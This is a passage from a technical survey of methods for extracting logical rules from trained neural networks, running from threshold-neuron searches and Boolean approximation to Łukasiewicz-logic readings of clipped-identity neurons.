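Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) introduced the terms "decompositional" and "pedagogical" and set out criteria for comparing methods: the kind of rules a method produces, how much it uses the network's internal structure, how widely it applies, how much computation it needs, and how good its rules are. Zhou describes four measures of rule quality in this framework. They are fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training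 runs classify test examples the same way), and comprehensibility, which depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule.

Exact translations always agree with the network, so they differ mainly in how easy they are to understand and how much computation they need. The "10 of 20" neuron shows how hard an exact rule list can be to understand.

According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, whether from a trained network or directly from data. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of other problems. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a given formula true.

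Rule extraction can be hard even when the answer is very short. Liu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a threshold network with one hidden layer can ever be 1. This is because such a network can compute any formula that joins ORs of three literals with AND. Each hidden neuron computes one OR, and the output neuron computes the AND. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network's shortest DNF is "false", so a method that always found the shortest DNF would solve satisfiability.

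Translating this network neuron by neuron is easy, but it only gives back the formula we started with, which is hard to simplify. A single threshold neuron doesn't have this problem, because we can tell whether it can ever fire by adding its positive weights to its bias.

### Validity intervals

Another approach is to prove rules about the whole network without assigning formulas to its hidden neurons. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun argues that translating neurons one by one depends on conditions that ordinary networks may not meet, such as few connections and activations close to 0 or 1. When a network spreads its knowledge over many hidden neurons, a single neuron typically does not represent a clear logical statement.

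Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, tests rules of the form "if every input lies in its given interval, then the class is C". It assumes that a counterexample exists and tries to derive a contradiction:

1. **Set the intervals.** The inputs get the intervals from the rule, and the output gets the range of values that would mean "not C". Every hidden neuron gets the full range from 0 to 1.
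2. **Undo the activation function.** The algorithm converts each neuron's interval into an interval for its weighted sum, which makes all the constraints between two layers linear.
3. **Go forwards.** Linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a linear expression under linear constraints, gives the range of each weighted sum that the previous layer allows. If this range is narrower than the current interval, the algorithm tightens the interval.
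4. **Go backwards.** The same constraints limit the neurons of the previous layer, so the algorithm tightens their intervals too.
5. **Repeat through all layers.** The intervals can only shrink or stay the same. If the constraints become contradictory, no counterexample exists and the rule holds.

Suppose a neuron with the logistic activation function has inputs x and y between 0 and 1, two weights of 4, and a bias of −6. It assigns class C when its output is above 0.5, which happens when its sum is above 0. To test the rule "if x ≥ 0.9 and y ≥ 0.8, then C", we assume the sum is at most 0. The forward step gives a lower bound of 3.6 + 3.2 − 6 = 0.8 for the sum. This contradicts the assumption, so the rule holds.

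For the rule "if x ≥ 0.9, then C", the smallest possible sum is −2.4, so the forward step finds no contradiction. The backward step shows that a counterexample needs 4y ≤ 6 − 3.6, so y is at most 0.6. The rule is false, but adding the condition y > 0.6 would make it true. If y were a hidden neuron, the algorithm would next pass y's narrower interval back to the previous layer.

For a single threshold neuron with 0/1 inputs, the forward step of validity interval analysis computes the same worst-case sum as subset search. Any rule the analysis proves is sound, but with several layers it can fail to prove a correct rule, because each interval describes only one neuron. In the XOR network, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ are never both 0, but giving each the interval from 0 to 1 still allows that combination.

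We can find rules to test by starting from a single training example and widening its intervals step by step for as long as the proof succeeds. We can also start from the rule "everything is in C" and split it into more specific rules whenever the proof fails. Zhou classes the method as pedagogical because its rules map inputs directly to outputs, although the proofs use the network's weights.

Thrun tested the first strategy on a network that had learned how the position of a robot arm depends on the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule had only two conditions (the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°) and covered 17.1% of all joint positions.

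The first rules covered far more of the space per rule than later ones. The first 10 covered 30.2%, the first 100 47.8%, the first 1,000 61.6%, and the first 10,000 84.4%. Thrun also wrote that 11 rules cover more than half of the space on average, which does not fit these figures. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of rules with a separate interval for each joint can cover the space completely. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that accurate and compact rule sets exist for every network.

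### An exact search with ordered weights

In 2007, Bader and colleagues returned to translating threshold neurons one by one, using a search that finds every shortest rule while testing fewer sets. We can again make all weights positive. The neurons take the values −1 and +1, so when some inputs are fixed at +1, the smallest possible weighted sum is the total of their weights minus the total of the other weights. A set of inputs is a "coalition" if this smallest sum reaches the threshold. The minimal coalitions, which contain no smaller coalition, are the rules of the shortest DNF.

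The algorithm adds inputs in order of weight, largest first. In the example network that computes XOR, one output neuron has weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 for the hidden neurons F, E, D and C, and a threshold of 4. The search proceeds as follows:

| Inputs fixed at +1 | Smallest sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | −11 | continue |
| F | −1 | continue |
| F, E | 5 | coalition, skip all larger sets that extend it |
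| F, D | 3 | continue |
| F, D, C | 5 | coalition |
| F, C | 1 | no coalition |
| E | −5 | continue |
| E, D | −1 | continue |
| E, D, C | 1 | no coalition, stop |

The algorithm can stop at the last row because E, D and C together are not enough, so no set without F is enough. It has tested 9 of the 16 possible sets to find this neuron's formula, (E AND F) OR (C AND D AND F). An earlier algorithm, COMBO, also searched a tree of combinations, but it had to build and sort whole levels of the tree, including parts that it might later discard. Bader and colleagues' algorithm builds each branch only when needed.

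They also search for "oppositions", sets of inputs that guarantee that a neuron is off. If a later formula contains NOT D when they combine the neurons, they can insert D's oppositions directly instead of negating D's formula and multiplying it out. They prove that the combined formula is sound and complete for any threshold network without loops.

The combined formula still needs simplifying, and unlike the formula for a single threshold neuron, it may have more than one shortest form. *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks* (Mayer-Eichberger, 2006), a bachelor thesis that contains an earlier version of the method, aims to simplify the parts before combining them. The thesis uses a network whose output is on unless the inputs p, q and r are all equal. Listing every input that activates it gives six rules, but three are enough: "r and not p", "q and not r", and "p and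 not q". Three others work equally well: "p and not r", "r and not q", and "q and not p".

Bader and colleagues measured how much work the search took on randomly generated neurons with up to 20 inputs. They counted the sets that the algorithm tested instead of reporting running times, because their program was only a preliminary version. The algorithm tested a small fraction of all sets, but the number tested still seemed to grow exponentially. In an improved version that stored intermediate results and looked for equivalent branches, the number of tests levelled off at about four per coalition found. On these random neurons, most of the remaining growth therefore came from the number of rules rather than from wasted tests.

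Bader and colleagues also trained networks on the MONKS problems, using a smooth activation function and doubling the weights until the neurons behaved almost like threshold neurons. After simplification, the first problem took four rules and the third took two. The second, which tests whether exactly two of six conditions hold, took 15 rules with six conditions each, whereas the M-of-N method had needed only two M-of-N conditions. They planned to investigate whether ideas from that method could speed up their search.

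### Checking a finished rule list

One worst-case sum is enough to check a rule for a single threshold neuron. Wurm (2025) distinguishes three questions about whole networks: whether a rule holds for a given network, whether any network could obey all the rules in a list (consistency), and whether the list leaves at most one possible output for every input (exhaustiveness).

Wurm considers several types of rules. Propositional rules restrict each number to an interval, as Thrun's do. Oblique rules can also use weighted sums, such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. M-of-N rules count how many such conditions hold. Under monotonicity rules, an output cannot fall when certain inputs rise or fall.

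| Question | Propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule hold for this ReLU network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Can any ReLU network obey all the rules? | co-NP-hard | always yes |
| Do the rules fix the output for every input? | co-NP-hard | always no |

The answers for monotonicity rules are trivial because every constant function obeys them. The first question is also co-NP-complete for threshold networks whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. Restricting a network to such simple weights therefore doesn't make its rules easy to check in general.

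Wurm shows that consistency is hard to check by constructing rules from any propositional formula S. The network must always output 0 under one rule and must output the value of S for every 0/1 input under the others. A network can satisfy all the rules only if S is never true, so checking consistency is at least as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

Wurm also proves that a finite list of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can fix the exact output of a ReLU network for all real inputs only if the network computes a constant function. Any non-constant ReLU network has a small region of inputs where its output changes steadily and where the condition of each rule holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly within this region before passing them to the network gives a different function. Its outputs there are all ones that the network already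 produced in the same region, so all the rules still hold.

The proof assumes rules whose conclusions mention only the output. A formula of Łukasiewicz logic can avoid this limit because its value varies with its inputs. The limit also doesn't apply to networks with 0/1 inputs, where a DNF with enough rules specifies the output for every input.

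## Approximating a neuron by a Boolean function, 1997 to 2001

The exact searches work for threshold neurons, whose output is either 0 or 1. Networks trained by backpropagation usually have smooth neurons instead. The output of the logistic function, S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no two-valued formula can equal it, even when every input is 0 or 1. Consider a neuron with output S(4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ − 3.5):

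| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | sum | output | rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5.5 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 |

If an output of at least 0.5 counts as 1, the last column is the truth table of x₁ AND (x₂ OR NOT x₃).

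Rounding the final neuron's output does little harm, since users who want a yes or no have to apply a cut-off anyway. Rounding a hidden neuron's output is riskier, because in the real network the next neuron receives the unrounded value, for example 0.62 rather than 1. Towell and Shavlik's method therefore needs hidden neurons that are almost fully on or off. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), existing decompositional methods assume a single hidden layer of such nearly binary neurons.

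### The nearest Boolean function

In *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, Tsukimoto (1997) proposed approximating each neuron by a Boolean function, regardless of how the network was trained. The method requires only that the activation function be monotone, meaning that it never switches between increasing and decreasing. Tsukimoto (2002) explains the reasoning and the algorithm in a patent filed in 1998, *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*.

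The possible 0/1 inputs of a neuron are the corners of a unit cube with one dimension per input. The neuron's values at the corners determine a polynomial. With two inputs it is

f(x, y) = f(1,1)xy + f(1,0)x(1 − y) + f(0,1)(1 − x)y + f(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y).

At each corner, exactly one of the four products is 1 and the others are 0. We can therefore treat the neuron as a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and a Boolean function as a list of 0s and 1s of the same length. Tsukimoto looks for the Boolean function g closest to f, meaning the one that minimises the sum of (f − g)² over all corners. Each corner contributes separately to this sum, so the best choice is g = 1 where f is at least 0.5 and g = 0 elsewhere.

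For the neuron in the table, the squared differences add up to about 0.36. Almost four fifths of this comes from the corners (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), where the neuron's output is closest to 0.5.

S(t) is at least 0.5 exactly when t is at least 0, so rounding a logistic neuron's output gives a threshold neuron with the same weights and bias. Any exact method for threshold neurons can then find the formula. Listing all 2ⁿ corners would take exponential time, so Tsukimoto's algorithm tests terms, which are ANDs of literals. The order of a term is its number of literals.

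1. **Start with single literals.** These are the terms of order one.
2. **Find the worst case.** For each term, compute the lowest output the neuron can have while the term is true. As in subset search, this takes only one sum, because the activation function is monotone.
3. **Keep or reject the term.** If the lowest output is at least 0.5, the term belongs to the formula, and the algorithm skips all longer terms that contain it.
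4. **Move to the next order.** Repeat the test for pairs, then triples, and stop at an order chosen in advance.
5. **Combine.** Join the accepted terms with OR, and substitute the formulas of the hidden neurons into the formula of the output neuron.

In the example, x₁ alone guarantees only 4 − 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, because x₃ might be 1. The other two single literals guarantee even less. The pairs x₁ AND x₂ and x₁ AND NOT x₃ guarantee 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, but x₂ AND NOT x₃ guarantees only −0.5. The result is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₃), the formula from the table.

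The worst-case test is still in use. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) describes how to extract rules from a trained model by searching for sets of weights whose sum exceeds the negative of the bias.

### What the limit on term length loses

The stopping point in step 4 makes the algorithm polynomial. If the sign of each weight decides whether its input appears with NOT, a neuron with 20 inputs has 210 terms of order one or two and 1,350 terms up to order three, compared with more than a million corners. Liu and colleagues point out that the running time is polynomial only if a constant bounds the length of the terms, and that the algorithm may find no function if that bound is too low.

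One of Tsukimoto's examples is a neuron with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 and a bias of −0.5. It fires when x₁ is true or when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all true, so the full formula is x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄). No pair of inputs without x₁ is enough to make it fire, so if we stop at order two, only x₁ remains. For the "at least 10 of 20" neuron, the same limit leaves no terms, so the extracted formula is "false", although the neuron fires on 59% of its inputs.

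Every accepted term is correct for the rounded neuron, so a single neuron's shortened formula can be false where the rounded neuron outputs 1, but never true where it outputs 0. When neurons are combined, both errors are possible. Suppose a hidden neuron h computes x AND y AND z, and the output neuron computes NOT h. With a limit of two literals per term, h becomes "false" and the output becomes "true", which is wrong when all three inputs are 1.

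Tsukimoto accepts the loss for readability and recommends choosing an order that people can still understand. Longer terms would not fix the five-input example, however. The neuron's sums range only from −0.5 to 0.75, so its output always stays between 0.38 and 0.68, and the formula is not very close to it even though it is the nearest Boolean function.

### How rounding errors compound

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, both with the weights from the table, and an output neuron that fires when the sum of their values reaches 1.5. After rounding, both hidden neurons have the formula x₁ AND (x₂ OR NOT x₃), and the output neuron is the AND of the two. The formula extracted for the whole network is therefore the same as for each hidden neuron.

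At (1, 0, 0) the rounded hidden values add up to 2, so the formula gives 1, but the unrounded values add up to 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24, and the network does not fire. It does fire at (1, 1, 0), where the sum is 1.94, and at (1, 1, 1), where it is 1.64. The network computes x₁ AND x₂, so the extracted formula has a condition involving x₃ that does not affect the network's output.

Rounding down causes the opposite error. With four such hidden neurons, the input (0, 1, 0) makes each one output 0.38. Each output rounds to 0, but their actual sum is 1.51, which makes the output neuron fire.

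If rounding changes the hidden values by e₁, …, eₘ and the output neuron has weights v₁, …, vₘ, its sum changes by v₁e₁ + … + vₘeₘ, where each error can be as large as 0.5. The formula is certain to be right only at inputs where the rounded sum is further from the threshold than these errors could move it. Choosing the nearest Boolean function for every neuron therefore does not necessarily give the nearest one for the network. In a deeper network, a neuron on the wrong side of its threshold passes a wrong value to the next layer, which adds its own rounding errors.

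Making the neurons steeper reduces the problem. If we multiply the weights and biases of the two hidden neurons by ten, each outputs 0.99 at (1, 0, 0), and the network agrees with the formula everywhere. The extracted formula stays the same, although the two networks compute different functions.

Tsukimoto's demonstration on XOR contains an error of this kind. The network has four logistic hidden neurons. The first, S(2.51x − 4.80y − 0.83), rounds to x AND NOT y, and the second, S(−4.90x + 2.83y − 1.12), rounds to NOT x AND y. Substitution gives XOR, and the other two hidden neurons do not appear in the formula. Tsukimoto concludes that the network would still compute XOR without them.

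The printed weights contradict this. At (0, 0) the first two hidden neurons output 0.30 and 0.25, which both round to 0. Their weights into the output neuron are 5.22 and 5.24, and its bias is −2.19. Without the other two hidden neurons, the output neuron's sum is 1.58 + 1.29 − 2.19 = 0.68, so its output is 0.66 and counts as 1. The reduced network computes NOT (x AND y). In the full network, the third hidden neuron has a weight of −4.88 into the output and keeps the sum below zero at this input. The extracted formula is correct for the full network, but it doesn't reliably show which neurons the network needs.

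The cut-off can be a value other than 0.5. Tsukimoto mentions choosing it by maximum likelihood, and *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) selects a separate splitting value for each neuron.

### Experiments on votes, mushrooms and irises

The patent's version of the algorithm tests terms only on the training data. One of its data sets records how members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues in 1984, and covers less than 1% of the 65,536 possible combinations of votes. Tsukimoto argues that the network's values outside the training data are only predictions, and that including them makes the formula less accurate.

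In an example from the patent, the neuron S(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 1) has the training inputs (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The algorithm accepts the terms x₁ and x₂ but rejects x₃ because no training example has x₃ = 1. The resulting formula, x₁ OR x₂, fits the training data, but at (0, 0, 1) it gives 0 while the neuron outputs 0.73. With this restriction, we can no longer use the formula extracted from the weights to predict how the neuron behaves on inputs outside the training data.

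The patent's algorithm also separates important inputs from unimportant ones. It starts with only the input that has the largest weight, measures the mean squared error between the formula and the neuron, and adds inputs until the error is small enough or starts to rise. The test for accepting a term uses the average value of each unimportant input instead of its worst-case value, so an accepted term no longer guarantees that the rounded neuron fires.

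For the voting data, Tsukimoto trained networks to tell Democrats from Republicans using the 232 records without missing votes. The networks had no, three or four hidden neurons. Tsukimoto trained each from three starting points and stopped at terms of order two. Under the same conditions, the mushroom networks classified 4,062 mushrooms as edible or poisonous from 22 characteristics. The iris data contain four measurements of flowers from three species.

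| Data | Runs | Accuracy of the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 9 | 97.4% in seven runs, 98.3% and 98.7% in the others |
| Mushrooms | 9 | 98.5% in seven runs, 97.0% and 97.4% in the others |
| Irises | 6 | 94.7% in five runs, 95.3% in the other |

The voting networks classified all 232 training records correctly, so a formula's accuracy on those records equals its fidelity to the network. A formula that scores 97.4% disagrees with the network on six records. Tsukimoto tested the formulas only on the training records, so the figures don't measure fidelity on other combinations of votes.

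The formula extracted from one network with three hidden neurons classifies a member as a Democrat if they voted against the physician fee freeze, or if they voted for the budget resolution, against the anti-satellite test ban and for the synfuels cutback. Its second term has three literals, although the limit was two, because the limit applies to each neuron's formula and substituting one formula into another can produce longer terms.

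Liu and colleagues obtained the same voting formula from three networks of their own, and it was 98.3% accurate. The mushroom result is less secure. Tsukimoto's formula calls a mushroom edible if its gills are broad and its odour is almond, anise or none. Liu and colleagues reported that this rule was 95.6% accurate on the 4,062 mushrooms, well below the patent's figure, and 94.5% accurate on all 5,644 mushrooms with no missing values. On the larger set, the decision-tree program C4.5 reached 98.7% with the odour condition alone, so the gill condition made the rule worse.

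Liu and colleagues also found that training a network too thoroughly can make the extracted formula longer. When they reduced the training loss of a mushroom network from 0.00258 to 0.00086, their own method returned a formula with more than 20 literals instead of four, even with terms limited to order three.

The iris measurements are continuous, so Tsukimoto scales them to lie between 0 and 1 and extends the logical connectives to that range. NOT f becomes 1 − f, f AND g becomes fg, and f OR g becomes f + g − fg. Tsukimoto also replaces every power of a variable with the variable itself, so x² becomes x. The resulting formulas show whether an output rises or falls with an input, but not how steeply.

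If c is petal length and d is petal width, the formula for the species setosa is (1 − c)(1 − d), or "short and narrow". The formula for virginica is cd, or "long and wide". The formula for versicolor is c + d − 2cd, or "long and narrow, or short and wide". The predicted species is the one whose formula has the highest value.

The description of versicolor is misleading because it leaves out petals of medium length and width, which the formula picks out. If length and width have the same scaled value p, the three formulas give (1 − p)², p² and 2p(1 − p), and the last, for versicolor, is the largest when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

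### Soundness without completeness

Garcez and colleagues (2001) instead required soundness. Their method starts from a partial ordering of the input vectors. The simplest case is a network whose weights are all positive. Turning on another input can then never lower the output, so if (1, 0, 1) activates the network, (1, 1, 1) must too and does not need to be tested. Pruning rules use the ordering to reduce the number of input vectors the algorithm must query, and simplification rules shorten the result.

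The method is sound and complete for regular networks. For these networks the extraction is pedagogical, so the algorithm does not need to round the hidden neurons.

Not every network has an ordering of this kind. In a network that computes XOR, for example, turning on x raises the output when y is 0 and lowers it when y is 1. But a single neuron with a monotone activation function always has one, once we replace each input that has a negative weight with its negation. Garcez and colleagues show that non-regular networks contain regular subnetworks. They extract rules from each subnetwork and combine the rules in a way that preserves soundness. In their 1998 report on the method, they state that they have to drop completeness in this step.

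We can see why the two properties come apart by returning to the hidden neurons from the table and their output neuron, which fires at 1.5. Suppose we count a hidden neuron as true only if its value is at least 0.8, and then assume no more than 0.8 for it. Otherwise we assume 0. Each hidden neuron's formula becomes x₁ AND x₂, and two true hidden neurons guarantee 1.6, so the rule "if x₁ and x₂, then 1" is sound. (For hidden neurons with negative weights into the output, we would have to assume the highest possible value instead.)

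With two hidden neurons, this rule is also complete. If we add a third identical neuron, the cautious method still finds only x₁ AND x₂. But the real sum at (1, 0, 0) is now 3 × 0.62 ≈ 1.87, so the network fires there and no rule covers that input. Rounding at 0.5 would give the right formula for this network but the wrong one for the network with two hidden neurons.

Because the extracted rules are incomplete, the network may output either 0 or 1 when no rule with the conclusion 1 applies. We could also extract sound rules for the conclusion 0, but some inputs might match no rule in either set. Garcez and colleagues report very high fidelity in their experiments, which suggests that such gaps can be small in practice. They claim to give up only completeness, but Mayer-Eichberger writes that the method loses both soundness and completeness on arbitrary networks.

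### Reducing the extracted rules

A correct set of rules can be far longer than necessary. Lehmann and colleagues ask when there is a single best way to shorten such a set. They start from the network's complete table of inputs and outputs, so no rounding is involved. They call a set of rules reduced if no rule contains repeated or contradictory conditions, and no rule just adds conditions to another rule with the same conclusion.

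If the rules may not contain NOT, and making more variables true never turns an output off, there is exactly one reduced set of rules, and it is also the smallest. The algorithm goes through the inputs from the fewest true variables to the most. Whenever the output is 1, it adds a rule with the true variables as its condition, unless an existing rule already covers that input. For "at least two of three", it adds no rules for the inputs with zero or one true variable, one rule for each of the three pairs, and none for the last input, which those rules already cover.

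This takes time exponential in the number of variables. In the journal version of their paper, Lehmann and colleagues note that the algorithm can stop early if we know the maximum rule length in advance. Tsukimoto's limit differs because it applies even if the neuron needs longer terms.

When rules may contain NOT, there can be several smallest sets of rules, and finding even one is harder. Lehmann and colleagues show that repeatedly merging rules that differ in one variable can leave a redundant rule.

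Lehmann and colleagues also build rule sets from scratch. With three variables there are 27 possible conditions, because each variable can be plain, negated or absent. A condition is allowed if the output is 1 wherever it holds and no shorter allowed condition is contained in it. In one of their examples, only 4 of the 27 are allowed. The algorithm repeatedly picks the allowed condition that covers the most inputs not yet covered, breaking ties in favor of shorter conditions.

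Some ties remain, and they can affect the result. In one example, two runs on the same four-variable function produce different rule sets, one with six rules and 17 literals and the other with five rules and 14 literals. Searching all rule sets in order of size would always find a smallest one, but would take much longer.

Lehmann and colleagues do not claim that their results are directly useful in practice. *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge*, by Labaf, Hitzler and Evans, later examined how far the results extend when some facts about the inputs are already known. These reductions do not change the function that the rules compute, so if the rules came from rounded neurons, the shorter set would contain the same errors.

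## Neurons as connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, 1998 to 2009

Rounding converts a neuron's graded output to one of two truth values. A second strategy keeps the graded output and uses a logic whose truth values are also graded. If a formula has exactly the same value as the neuron at every input, we can substitute it into the next layer without introducing errors that would compound.

### The connectives

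In Łukasiewicz logic, a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. Four connectives do most of the work:

| Formula | Definition | x = 0.7, y = 0.6 | x = ½, y = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ⊗ y ("and") | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| x ⊕ y ("or") | min(1, x + y) | 1 | 1 |
| ¬x ("not") | 1 − x | 0.3 | ½ |
| x ⇒ y ("if x, then y") | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.9 | 1 |

These are the ordinary Boolean connectives when x and y are 0 or 1, but they behave differently for values in between. The value of x ⊗ y is 1 minus the amounts by which x and y fall short of 1, so ½ ⊗ ½ = 0. Ten statements that are each 0.9 true also give 0 when joined with ⊗, because the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1.

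Some familiar Boolean laws still hold. For example, ¬(x ⊗ y) equals ¬x ⊕ ¬y, and x ⇒ y equals ¬x ⊕ y. In Boolean logic "x or x" is x, but here x ⊕ x is min(1, 2x), so repeating a variable works like multiplying it by a whole number. We also cannot multiply out brackets. With all three variables at ½, x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) is ½ ⊗ 1 = ½, while (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z) is 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. We therefore cannot, in general, use the step that turned the XOR network's formula into DNF.

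The smaller of x and y can also be written as the formula x ⊗ (x ⇒ y). For x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, x ⇒ y is 0.9, so the formula gives 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6.

### One neuron per connective

The definitions contain only sums, whole numbers and cut-offs at 0 and 1. A neuron with the clipped identity σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)) as its activation function computes the same kind of expression. For example, σ(x + y − 1) is x ⊗ y, because x + y − 1 never exceeds 1 and only the cut-off at 0 matters. With weights of 1 or −1, a neuron with two inputs can compute eight formulas:

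| Weights of x and y | Lower bias | Higher bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −1: x ⊗ y | 0: x ⊕ y |
| 1, −1 | 0: x ⊗ ¬y | 1: x ⊕ ¬y |
| −1, 1 | 0: ¬x ⊗ y | 1: ¬x ⊕ y, or x ⇒ y |
| −1, −1 | 1: ¬x ⊗ ¬y | 2: ¬x ⊕ ¬y |

With any other whole-number bias, the output is always 0 or always 1. XOR is missing from the table, as it was for threshold neurons, but three neurons can compute it as (x ⊗ ¬y) ⊕ (¬x ⊗ y). This formula equals |x − y| when x and y are between 0 and 1.

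We can turn any formula into a network by using one neuron for each connective. Leandro (2009), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Logics Using Neural Networks*, does this for (x ⊗ y ⇒ z) ⊕ (z ⇒ w). The first layer computes x ⊗ y and z ⇒ w and copies z with a neuron of weight 1 and bias 0. The second layer computes (x ⊗ y) ⇒ z and copies z ⇒ w, and the last neuron joins the two with ⊕. The example shows the wiring well, but the formula is always 1, because if neither implication reaches 1, their sum is 2 − (x ⊗ y) + w, which is at least 1.

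### McNaughton's theorem

In Boolean logic every truth table has a formula. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) contrasts this with Łukasiewicz logic, where only some functions on the unit cube have one. McNaughton determined which ones in 1951. A function from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] is the truth function of a Łukasiewicz formula if and only if

- it is continuous,
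- it consists of finitely many linear pieces, and
- every coefficient in every piece, including the constant term, is a whole number.

Such functions are now called McNaughton functions. One direction of the theorem is easy, because a single variable meets all three conditions, and adding two such functions, subtracting 1 or cutting off at 0 or 1 preserves them. The other direction requires a formula for every such function. According to *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025), a constructive proof came only after McNaughton's original one.

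A formula may have to use the same variable several times. For example, the neuron σ(3x − 1) has the formula (x ⊗ x) ⊕ (x ⊗ (x ⊕ x)). At x = 0.4 the two parts are 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.2, and at x = 0.6 they are 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8. Both totals match the neuron's output.

Many simple functions have no Łukasiewicz formula. The function x/2 has a slope that is not a whole number, the product xy is not piecewise linear, and a threshold neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 as its inputs vary continuously. The constant ½ has no formula either. When all inputs are 0 or 1, a linear piece with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number value, so every Łukasiewicz formula equals 0 or 1 at those inputs.

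The last point rules out the logistic neurons that Tsukimoto rounded. A neuron that outputs 0.62 at the input (1, 0, 0) has no exact formula in Łukasiewicz logic either, so we have to change the network as well as the logic. A clipped-identity neuron with whole-number weights and bias always computes a McNaughton function, as does any network of such neurons, so both have exact formulas. For fractional weights we need a richer logic, such as the one that Amato, Di Nola and Gerla match with rational weights in *Neural Networks And Rational McNaughton Functions*.

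### What Castro and Trillas established

In *The logic of neural networks*, Castro and Trillas (1998) proved an equivalence between multilayer feedforward networks and linear combinations of Łukasiewicz propositions. The result does not provide one formula per network, because a linear combination of propositions need not be equivalent to a formula. In 0.5x + 0.3(x ⊗ y), for example, the propositions x and x ⊗ y belong to the logic, but the coefficients 0.5 and 0.3 and the addition do not. By McNaughton's theorem, no formula computes even 0.5x, a linear combination of one proposition.

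Heiman and colleagues similarly call the theorem "not quite a straightforward logical characterisation". They describe it as covering networks with real parameters and a squashing function on every layer.

Leandro's papers rely on the narrower observation, which they also credit to Castro and Trillas, that each connective can be computed by a single clipped-identity neuron. The introduction to Leandro's 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that any such neuron with weights of −1, 0 or 1 is a connective, which is true only if the neuron also has the right bias.

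### Reading a neuron from its signs and bias

Suppose a clipped-identity neuron has n inputs with weight −1, p inputs with weight 1, and a whole-number bias b. Inputs with weight 0 play no part. Leandro's classification needs only these three numbers:

- If b = 1 − p, the neuron is a conjunction. It joins all its inputs with ⊗ and negates those with weight −1.
- If b = n, the neuron is a disjunction. It joins the same literals with ⊕.

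To prove the first case, we start with inputs that all have weight 1 and show that

x₁ ⊗ … ⊗ xₖ = max(0, x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)).

For k = 2 this is the definition of ⊗. Suppose it holds for k inputs with sum s, and add another input y. If s − (k − 1) is at least 0, the left side becomes max(0, s − (k − 1) + y − 1), which is max(0, s + y − k). If s − (k − 1) is negative, the first k inputs give 0, and 0 ⊗ y is 0. The formula also gives 0, because s + y − k is at most s − (k − 1). So it holds for k + 1 inputs.

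If n of the literals are negated, each negated literal contributes 1 − xᵢ instead of xᵢ, which adds n to the constant term and changes the sign of n inputs. With n + p literals, the constant becomes n − (n + p − 1) = 1 − p, which is the bias in the classification. The cut-off at 1 has no effect, because the sum is at most p + (1 − p) = 1.

In the second case, b = n. The smallest possible sum is then 0, so the neuron adds up its literals and caps the total at 1.

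The neuron σ(−x + y + z + b) has n = 1 and p = 2. It computes ¬x ⊗ y ⊗ z when b = −1 and ¬x ⊕ y ⊕ z when b = 1. When b = 0, it matches no single connective, and neurons like this need separate treatment.

This test takes far less computation than a subset search because we only have to count signs and compare the bias with two numbers, however many inputs the neuron has. But ordinary training hardly ever produces weights of exactly −1, 0 or 1, so Leandro built this requirement into the training.

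### Training towards whole numbers

Leandro calls the process of driving weights to whole numbers crystallization. The full procedure searches for a network that fits the data and consists of readable neurons:

1. **Start small.** Create a simple network with random weights. Leandro's implementation has three hidden layers, the last with a single neuron.
2. **Train with a pull towards whole numbers.** If the fit is poor, try new random weights, and after a fixed number of failures try a larger network.
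3. **Round.** Replace every weight and bias by a whole number. If this spoils the fit, go back to step 2.
4. **Prune.** Remove connections that the network does not need.
5. **Read.** Apply the classification to each neuron and substitute the formulas into one another.

The training in step 2 uses the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples and J the table of their derivatives with respect to the weights. Each step changes the weights w to

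w − [JᵀJ + μ·diag(JᵀJ)]⁻¹Jᵀe,

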